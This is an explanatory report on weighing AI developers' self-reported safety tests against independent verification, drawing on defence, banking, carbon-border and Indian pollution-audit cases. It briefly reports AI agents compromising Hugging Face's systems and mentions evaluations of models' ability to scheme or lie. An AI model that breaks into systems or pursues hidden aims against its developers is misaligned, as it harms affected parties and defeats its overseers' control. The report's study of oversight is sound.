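# How much credit to give AI developers' own checks compared with independent verification

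## What it means to give credit to a self-report

Companies that build artificial intelligence also run most of the tests on it. Before a release, a developer measures what its new model can do, looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and publishes some of the results. Governments, customers and the public learn most of what they know about the model from these self-reports, which are claims about a system or organisation made by the party whose compliance or capability is in question. Other industries have long paired self-reports with outside checks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed the same for AI, partly to address doubts about whether developers have good reason to report accurately on themselves.

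Suppose a developer reports to a regulator that its model passed a required safety test, which the regulator did not watch. The report's credit is the weight the regulator gives it when judging the developer. The regulator could give it full credit, as if its own staff had done the work, or none, but the sensible amount is usually somewhere in between. The right amount depends on who did the checking and what the developer stood to gain from the result.

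### First, second and third parties

The usual terms for who performs a check come from trade in manufactured goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, sorts checks by the checker's relation to the product, process or organisation being checked. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. A second-party checker has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. The standard gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of second parties, because they represent users.

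Writers on AI have not kept to this scheme, and they differ on how to classify an accountancy firm that a developer hires to audit its model. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under EU law, the firm is a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call it an "external" auditor, and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the audited organisation did not hire. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the hired firm is a third party, and a second party can be another team in the same company. Raji, Xu and colleagues noted the confusion in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audit systems across industries. Yet their own example of a conventional third-party audit is a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation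 to carry out.

Readers can therefore learn little about a check from its label alone. In the following chapters, a third-party audit is a check by any outside organisation against stated claims or standards, even if the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Independent verification is a narrower term for a check by someone who neither built the system nor gains from the result, and who can choose their own methods.

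### Four things "independent" can mean

An outsider can be independent in some respects but not others, so it matters who performs the test, who chooses the tester, who pays, and who controls publication. The leading AI companies now largely control all of this, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how governments might license private bodies to assess AI.

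Moving the test itself outside the company can limit what the tester sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements benefit from inside access but lack the credibility of a party with no conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have no conflict but see too little to judge the risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), which warns that companies assessing themselves have better access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving than outsiders would be.

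An evaluator can also take part in a test without having authority over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. Adan and colleagues judge independence by whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval. By that measure, many named participants in evaluations are not independent.

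Developers usually choose who tests their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. A tester that the developer can turn away has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a stronger reason if the developer also pays for the testing. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take the same securities to another.

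That failure depended on the audited party both paying the auditor and choosing it, though. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person" and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm still pays. American drug companies likewise pay fees towards the government's review of their products. Payment is less of a threat when the audited party cannot switch reviewers. Some outsiders also depend less on developers than others do. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for the group but would not threaten its existence.

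Developers and evaluators have recently fought hardest over what evaluators can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

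Outside evaluators can face a softer kind of pressure even when nobody vetoes anything. The non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

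Readers can rarely work out these arrangements from the published results. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside groups on how fully they disclosed the context of the work, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.15 for disclosing how evaluators were selected and compensated; three reports scored 1 and the other seventeen scored 0. The average for disclosing evaluators' access and resources was 0.35. These scores measure only reporting, so a low score does not show that the testing was bad, only that readers lack the information to judge it.

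### Compliance and capability

"The model passed" can also mean different things depending on the type of check. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what it promised or what the law requires, while a capability evaluation tests what the model can do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes both, along with tests for problematic behaviour such as lying. Passing one doesn't imply passing the other. For example, a company can keep every promise in its safety policy and still have a model that could help someone build a weapon.

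The difference matters for credit because insiders can answer one question more reliably than the other. A company's staff know whether it ran the promised tests, or can look it up, and an outsider can sample the records, so the main doubt about a self-report on this question is whether it is candid. But nobody at the company knows everything the model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the test setup (the tools, prompts, computing budget and surrounding software) failed to bring it out. An honest developer can therefore be wrong about its own model, as can an honest outsider. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is hard to be sure that results generalize much beyond the settings of the test.

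### Credit as weight of evidence

Probability theory gives a way to say what credit amounts to. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough, takes the weight of a piece of evidence from the distance between two probabilities: how likely the claim was before the evidence arrived (the prior) and how likely it is afterwards (the posterior). Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If C is the claim that a firm complies and E is the evidence, then

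P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The left side is the odds of compliance after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before seeing it. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, compares how often a compliant firm would produce this evidence with how often a non-compliant one would. If both would produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the evidence deserves no credit, even if it sounds reassuring.

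Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that the regulator thinks a firm is 80% likely to comply before any test, which is odds of 4 to 1. An independent test passes 95% of compliant firms and 10% of non-compliant ones. When firms report on themselves, 99% of compliant firms and 60% of non-compliant ones say they pass.

| Evidence | Rate among compliant firms | Rate among non-compliant firms | Likelihood ratio | Chance of compliance afterwards |
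|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pass | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | about 97% |
| Self-reported pass | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | about 87% |
| Independent failure | 5% | 90% | about 0.056 | about 18% |
| Self-reported failure | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | about 9% |

The independent pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, from 4 to 1 to 38 to 1. The self-reported pass raises them only to 6.6 to 1, which increases the regulator's confidence from 80% to about 87%.

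A failure, unlike a pass, is stronger evidence when the developer reports it than when an independent tester does. After an independent failure, there is still an 18% chance that the firm complies, because a sound firm fails an outsider's test by bad luck one time in twenty. After a self-reported failure, the chance is only 9%, because a sound firm almost never announces a failure that it did not have. A regulator therefore has reason to discount a developer's good news, but if it also discounted the bad news, it would lose the most informative evidence the developer could give.

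A regulator that relies on self-reports learns of a fault only if the firm reports it. In the example, 60% of the non-compliant firms report a pass and the regulator hears nothing more from them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) made this point in Fortune about a series of hacking incidents involving AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which the public knew of only because the companies chose to disclose them. (Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verification bodies, so he has an interest here too.) An admission is strong evidence about the fault it admits but much weaker evidence that there are no others. After Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he found some of its disclosures alarming but still had a moderately better opinion of the company, provided it was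 not silently leaving out the worst.

The 60% could also fall if firms expected audits. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a proposer who gains V if a non-compliant action gets through and loses L if an audit catches the misreport, which happens with probability p. Ignoring the cost of preparing either report, the proposer expects no gain from misreporting once p(V + L) is at least V. If the loss is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough. Occasional checks can therefore make unchecked self-reports more reliable. If the threat of an audit cut the share of non-compliant firms reporting a pass from 60% to 20%, an unverified "pass" would raise the regulator's estimate to about 95% instead of 87%.

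Pressure to disclose can also make self-reports less informative. NTIA cites a software trade association's warning that forcing firms to publish internal assessments would make them examine themselves less thoroughly. A firm can truthfully report that it found no faults because it did not look for them.

Real cases rarely supply numbers this clean. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind's models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. The outside reviewers recommend thinking in likelihood ratios but give no single figures in their main text, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real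 use. The reviewers instead describe the strength of the evidence in words, such as "moderate confirmation" of a narrow claim. The arithmetic is more useful for identifying which question to ask (would a bad firm have reported this too?) than for producing a percentage.

### Which way the incentive points

So far, the developer has wanted a "pass", but with capability tests the result it wants depends on the test. A high score on an ordinary benchmark, such as one for mathematics or programming, attracts customers and investors. But the developer gains from a low score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because a high score brings costly safeguards and perhaps a delayed release.

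The likely error depends on what the developer is testing for. A developer chasing a high benchmark score has every reason to find the best prompts and tools and to spend heavily on computing, so the result may overstate how well the model will perform for customers. The same developer has less reason to try hard when testing for a dangerous ability, and a half-hearted attempt gives a low score that looks like safety, even if nobody falsifies anything. A regulator should therefore discount a high mathematics score and a low weapons score, but take a self-reported high weapons score very seriously.

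Some test results can help or hurt a developer, depending on who reads them. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, alarms regulators but attracts security firms. Outsiders can have a preferred answer too. A hired evaluator who wants repeat business leans towards the client, and one already convinced that the technology is dangerous may lean the other way. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want neutrality to be an explicit professional requirement. They would let evaluators hold views, provided those views don't decide the finding in advance.

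### Many checks, one blind spot

The natural remedy for an unreliable check is to have several. Much of the checking in AI is already divided among developers, their contractors, non-profit groups and government institutes, and no single body is responsible for the whole. Whether more checkers help depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of five checks misses a given fault 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%, so five poor checks combine into a fairly good one. But if all five miss the same faults, together they still miss 60%, and the four extra checks only make the testing look more thorough.

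Most cases will fall between these extremes. Suppose 30% of faults are in places that none of the five checkers examines, and the five err independently on the rest, with each still missing 60% of all faults. About 31% of faults then escape all five, and adding a hundred more checkers of the same kind could never bring that figure below 30%.

Checkers can develop the same blind spots because they have similar training and spend time with the same people. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators whose friendships and ideas about which risks matter overlap heavily with those of developers' staff. They repeat other researchers' warning of an ideological "monoculture".

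Different checkers may also depend on the same material. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation. Reuters reported that it took six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. Ten teams working from the first set would all have had the same gaps. Raji and colleagues found that the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed AI medical devices, so its checks had the same limits as the companies' checks.

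A check can miss a problem because its method doesn't measure it. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this only after an outside project, the Gender Shades audit, had looked for such differences. Some groups turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Having more laboratories repeat the old procedure would not have revealed this. Having a single public tester run everything would not solve the problem either, because that tester would have its own blind spots.

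*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* states formally that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more it differs from the first. In the regulator's example, passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance of compliance from 97% to 99.7%, while a rerun that was bound to repeat the first result would leave it at 97%. A rerun can still expose a score that the developer misreported, but finding a fault that the developer's test could not detect requires a different test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming developers' claims and adding "methodological independence" as separate benefits of outside assessment.

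## Written discounts in defence, banking and carbon rules

Regulators rarely have the data to calculate a likelihood ratio for every firm that reports to them. Some instead write a discount into the rules in advance and apply it to careful and careless firms alike. The US Department of Defense put a low-confidence label on contractors' own cybersecurity scores. International banking rules limit how far a bank's own risk model can lower its capital requirement. The European Union's carbon border levy replaces unverified emissions data with a deliberately pessimistic figure.

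### The "Low" label on defence contractors' scores

Defence contractors keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. The Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, requires them to protect it by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These requirements cover areas including who can log in to a system and how the firm responds to a break-in.

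A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. For each one it misses, it subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how serious the gap is. A contractor that met none would score -203, and one that meets half can score well below zero if it misses the heavily weighted ones.

A 2020 rule in the Federal Register set out three depths of assessment and assigned each a confidence level. In a Basic assessment, the contractor reviews its own security plan and scores itself. *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2022), the contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, gave the result a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". In a Medium assessment, government staff review the contractor's self-assessment, read its documents and question it about them. In a High assessment, they also check that the security measures exist and work on the contractor's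 systems.

This is a very plain default discount, but the label had little practical effect. A contractor needed a recent score on file to be eligible for work, but the clause set no minimum score. The "Low" label did not reduce the score or bar anyone from bidding. A contracting officer who saw a score of 104 with "Low" beside it had to decide alone how much to trust it.

One contractor that reported 104 was MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force. The score, which it posted in January 2021, implied that it was missing at most six requirements. It then hired a consultant to look for gaps and, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*, learned that, as of July 2022, it had implemented only 22% of the requirements and its true score was -142. The two scores were 246 points apart on a 313-point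 scale. Up to the day it posted the 104, MORSECORP had also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems, which a Basic assessment is supposed to review.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in place for almost a year after the consultant's finding. It posted a new score of 57 in June 2023, three months after the Justice Department subpoenaed it, according to JD Supra's *Cybersecurity Enforcement*. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises firms that knowingly bill the government on false grounds. As part of the settlement, the company accepted responsibility for facts listed in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

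MORSECORP chose and paid the consultant who found the score of -142, two conditions that usually make a hired auditor suspect. But the consultant's job was to tell the company what to fix, and a flattering score would have been useless for that. The problem arose afterwards, because only the company saw the result and it decided whether to pass it on. The allegations then came from its own head of security, not from a government re-check.

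MORSECORP is an extreme case, and good official figures on the general accuracy of self-scores are hard to find. The nearest substitute is a 2019 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General. The auditors picked 26 of 12,075 larger contractors, without aiming for a statistically representative sample, and examined the security controls at nine of them. They found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The audit came before the scoring rule, so it could not compare a contractor's own score with an inspector's.

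Contractors have become less sure of their own scores, even as those scores have risen. In a yearly survey commissioned by CyberSheath, a company that sells them compliance services, the average self-assessed score rose from -25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that 94% of contractors were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy in 2024, but only 65% were in 2026. The survey doesn't establish whether contractors inflated their scores. Confidence may have fallen only because firms preparing for outside audits learned how much the requirements demand. The early averages also show that many firms admit to bad scores, and a low self-reported score such as -25 is more credible than a high one such as 104.

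### From self-scores to outside assessors, and back

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it set up in 2020 and simplified in 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes it in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026). The programme divides contractors by the sensitivity of the information they handle:

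| Level | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor, every three years, or an accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. An outside assessor at Level 2 would read the company's policies and technical records, interview staff and test selected security measures, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The company pays the assessor, but a separate body accredits the assessment firms, and government staff check those firms' own security.

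The Pentagon planned to phase in these requirements. Phase I began on November 10, 2025 and relied on self-assessments. Phase II, which would require outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts, was due on November 10, 2026, but in July 2026 the Department of War announced its immediate suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). During the suspension, programme managers may ask only for Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessments, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. A memo of September 3 told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments, and MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the pause was still in place at the time of a congressional hearing on November 18. Phase I therefore remains in force, and the department relies on self-assessments plus some government-led assessments of its own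 choosing.

Cost was the main reason for the suspension. The Pentagon had estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between about $4,000 and $118,000, depending on the type. The head of a five-person company told the November hearing that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass. Suppliers also complained of long waits, and some told Reuters that they were reconsidering defence work (*Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, while the Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies. Many of those companies would never have needed an outside assessment, but GAO had already warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

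The strongest defence of outside checks came from Matthew Travis, who runs The Cyber AB, the body that accredits the assessors. He argued in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC* that defence contractors had already tried self-assessment and that it had failed. His organisation would lose much of its purpose if the Pentagon disagreed. Still, the Pentagon justified the pause by citing the cost of outside checks, and its announcement included no evidence that contractors' self-scores had become reliable.

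The department may also have dropped the "Low" label. According to Summit 7's *DFARS 7997 (7020)*, a guide from a compliance firm, a 2026 rewrite of the procurement rules removed the Basic self-assessment from the clause and kept the Medium and High ones. CMMC records show whether a company assessed itself or had an outsider do it, but give no confidence level for either. If the guide is right, the department removed its written warning about self-scores in the same year that it came to depend on them more.

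The threat of prosecution remains. The law firm Skadden, in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), told clients that their exposure under the False Claims Act was, if anything, greater now that self-assessment had become the primary means of enforcement. In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments, as Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports. The government alleged no specific data breach, so a false report can be expensive even without one. But the alleged conduct began in January 2018, and the prospect of a penalty eight years later gives contractors only a weak reason to be careful.

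### A floor under banks' own risk models

Banks have more freedom than defence contractors, because regulators let them design the method for measuring their own risk as well as report the results. A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which takes the first losses when loans go bad. Regulators require more capital for riskier lending. They multiply each loan by a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital of at least 8% of that total, plus buffers.

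In the standard calculation, the regulator sets the weights in tables. Since the Basel II agreement of 2004, a bank can instead use its own records to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, if its supervisor approves the model, and a formula turns the estimate into a weight. The argument for allowing this was that banks know more about their borrowers than the tables capture. But a bank that estimates lower risk needs less capital, and shareholders usually prefer to put up less.

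In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared German loans assessed under banks' own models with loans still under the standard calculation. They could do this because German banks moved their loans to the model-based approach in stages. The models that banks used for regulatory purposes underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than the others, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

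Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under their own models, while the estimates they gave the regulator showed less risk. This suggests that they knew these borrowers were riskier and priced the loans accordingly. Although the period included the financial crisis, the rates make it harder to believe that the low estimates came from bad luck rather than bias.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. Several American banks often share one large loan, and each must estimate the chance that the borrower will default. Because the borrower is identical, any disagreement must come from the banks. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in estimated default probability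 could be as large as one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

The German banks had their supervisor's approval to use their models, so approval had not removed the bias there. The final Basel III rules, which the Basel Committee of bank supervisors agreed in 2017, kept internal models but added an "output floor":

counted risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own-model total) and (72.5% × standard total)

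If a bank's loans come to €100 billion of risk-weighted assets in the standard calculation, the floor is €72.5 billion. The table shows the bank's minimum capital, at 8%, for different results from its own model.

| Own-model total | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| €85 billion | €6.8 billion | €6.8 billion |
| €75 billion | €6.0 billion | €6.0 billion |
| €60 billion | €4.8 billion | €5.8 billion |

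The floor limits large understatements of risk but not moderate ones. Suppose a bank's honest estimate would be €85 billion. Without the floor, lowering it to €60 billion would save the bank €2 billion of capital. With the floor, the same change would save €1 billion, because going below €72.5 billion brings no further saving. The bank could still save €800 million by lowering its estimate to €75 billion, which is above the floor.

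The floor also applies to the bank's total and not to each loan, so a bank can be optimistic about one group of borrowers if it is cautious enough about another. Once the floor binds, the bank's own estimates stop affecting its minimum capital. The bank could then swap safer loans for riskier ones with the same standard weight without needing more capital, which is the problem that internal models were meant to solve.

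Countries are introducing the floor gradually. Under the EU's timetable it started at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the example could still report €60 billion and hold only €4.8 billion.

### Pessimistic defaults for carbon imports

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the greenhouse gases that factories abroad released in making goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. It is meant to make foreign producers face a carbon price similar to the one EU producers pay. The charge has applied to imports since January 2026 and depends on emissions from factories that EU officials mostly never visit.

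An importer can use a factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise the EU applies a default value for that product and country of origin, plus a mark-up. For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to S&P Global. For fertilisers it is 1%. In a 2026 correction to the rules, the European Commission removed marked-up values from its tables, because rounding could make them inconsistent, and moved the calculation to the levy's online registry. The Commission must revise the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027.

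GreenSutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?*, a consultancy's guide, gives the example of hot-rolled flat steel from India, which has a default of 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of steel. With the mark-up, the default becomes 4.71 in 2026, 5.14 in 2027 and 5.56 from 2028. At an illustrative carbon price of €80 a tonne, the mark-up adds about €34 to the cost of each tonne of steel in 2026 and about €103 in 2028.

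Some of the defaults were already pessimistic before the mark-up. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* explains that the Commission could revise a product's default for a country if the country supplied over 3% of EU imports and the Commission had more than 30 figures for that product and country from the levy's trial period, when importers reported emissions but paid nothing. It could then replace the original default with the 90th percentile of those figures, if this was higher, so that roughly nine in ten of them lay at or below the default. EUROMETAL thought the review favoured the steelmakers' position. High defaults make rival imports dearer, so the parties arguing over how pessimistic the defaults should be have their own interests in the outcome.

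A simple example shows why the default has to be worse than average. Suppose five steel mills emit 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 tonnes per tonne of steel, and verification is free. If the regulator sets the default at the average, 4, the mills at 2 and 3 will have their emissions verified. The mills at 5 and 6 will skip verification and pay as if they emitted 4, so the regulator undercounts their emissions by a total of 3 tonnes. If it adds 30%, the default becomes 5.2, and the mill at 5 also gains from verification. Only the mill at 6 stays on the default, and the undercount falls to 0.8 tonnes.

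If verification is cheap and a mill still does not seek it, the regulator can therefore guess that the mill's emissions are high. This guess is less reliable for a small mill, because the verifier's fee might be more than the mill would save through the lower charge.

The rules also allow partial verification. According to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*, a steelmaker that cannot verify some of the materials it bought can use actual figures for its own production and default values for those materials. The mark-up then applies only to the unverified materials.

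Nobody yet knows how well this works in practice or what share of importers chose verification over the default, because their first annual declarations, for goods imported in 2026, are not due until September 2027.

### What each device does to the incentive to report honestly

The audit model in the previous chapter compared the gain from a false report (V) with the chance of being caught (p) and the loss that follows (L). Each of the three devices affects this calculation differently.

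A contractor that posted a false 104 got the same access to contracts as one that had earned that score, and the "Low" label did not make an audit or a penalty more likely. The label could help readers decide how much to rely on a score, and it might have helped officials choose whom to inspect. But any pressure to be honest came from the False Claims Act and from employees willing to report their employers.

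The floor lowers V, but only for large understatements. The default removes V for an importer without a verifier. The EU ignores the unverified figure, so the importer gains nothing by understating it.

| | Confidence label | Output floor | Pessimistic default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of an unverified figure | Counts in full, with a warning | A supervisor must first approve the model; the result then counts down to 72.5% of the standard total | Does not count; the regulator uses its own figure |
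| Gain from a small misstatement | Unchanged | Unchanged above the floor | None |
| Gain from a large misstatement | Unchanged | Capped | None |
| Way out for an accurate reporter | A government assessment, if officials choose to do one | None | An accredited verifier |

All three rules are open to the objection that they treat accurate reporters like dishonest ones. A mill that truthfully reports 3 tonnes pays as if it emitted 5.56, and a contractor that really scored 104 gets the same "Low" as MORSECORP. Firms have less reason to spend money on getting their reports right if careless reports get the same credit as honest ones.

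The usual reply is that an accurate firm can escape the discount by having its figures verified. This is a good answer for the mill, because at €80 a tonne, replacing 5.56 with a verified 3 saves about €205 per tonne of steel. That would soon cover a verifier's fee for any sizeable exporter. The discount then becomes a charge for staying unchecked, which falls mainly on firms with something to hide.

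The reply is weaker for defence contractors. A contractor could not order a Medium or High assessment for itself. CMMC was supposed to let contractors use private assessors instead, but there were only 633 of them, and small firms found this option very expensive. Now that contracts cannot require an outside assessment, a company that pays for one gains little over a competitor that scores itself.

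The floor applies however thoroughly a supervisor checks a bank's model, so a bank with truly safe loans and an honest total of €60 billion must still hold an extra €1 billion of capital. There is a reason for this, even though it looks like the least fair of the three devices. A verifier can examine a mill's fuel records, and an assessor can test whether a login system works, but nobody can inspect the probability that a borrower will default over the coming years. By the time enough loans have gone bad to test the estimate, the bank's capital has already proved sufficient or insufficient. Where a check can establish the answer, it makes sense to let firms escape a discount through verification. Otherwise, a floor makes more sense. This distinction matters for any plan to discount AI developers' reports.

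Letting firms escape the default through verification also shifts the temptation to cheat from the report to the verification. Suppose an Indian mill really emits 5.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. With an honest verifier, it would be charged for 0.06 tonnes less than the default, saving about €5 per tonne of steel in 2028. With a verifier willing to sign off on 3 tonnes, it would save €205. A harsher default makes a lenient verifier more valuable to the mill, especially if the mill can choose which one to hire.

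## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator on 473 factories to test what would happen if factories couldn't do this. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, so the economists could estimate how often a hired auditor's "pass" was false.

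### How factories hired their auditors

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court then ordered the most polluting kinds of plant to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had about 20,000 plants to regulate.

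An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for a false report.

But plants could shop around for an auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board did nothing with the results.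 The court refused in 2010 and ordered that the data must not "collect dust in the archives of the office" (quoted in Pande 2016, a teaching case on the scheme).

### Four changes at once

The economists randomly picked 233 of the 473 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
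| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The technicians came from engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for business. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the technicians' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee remained 45,000 rupees.

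Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants still audited under the old system. Those plants' auditors didn't know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

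The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did, which counts against an innocent explanation. If plants were saving money by cleaning their emissions only as much as the law required, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

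The pattern was similar across eight air and water pollutants. The first two rows of the table come from the experiment's estimates, and the third follows from them by arithmetic.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | at most 66% | at most 92% |

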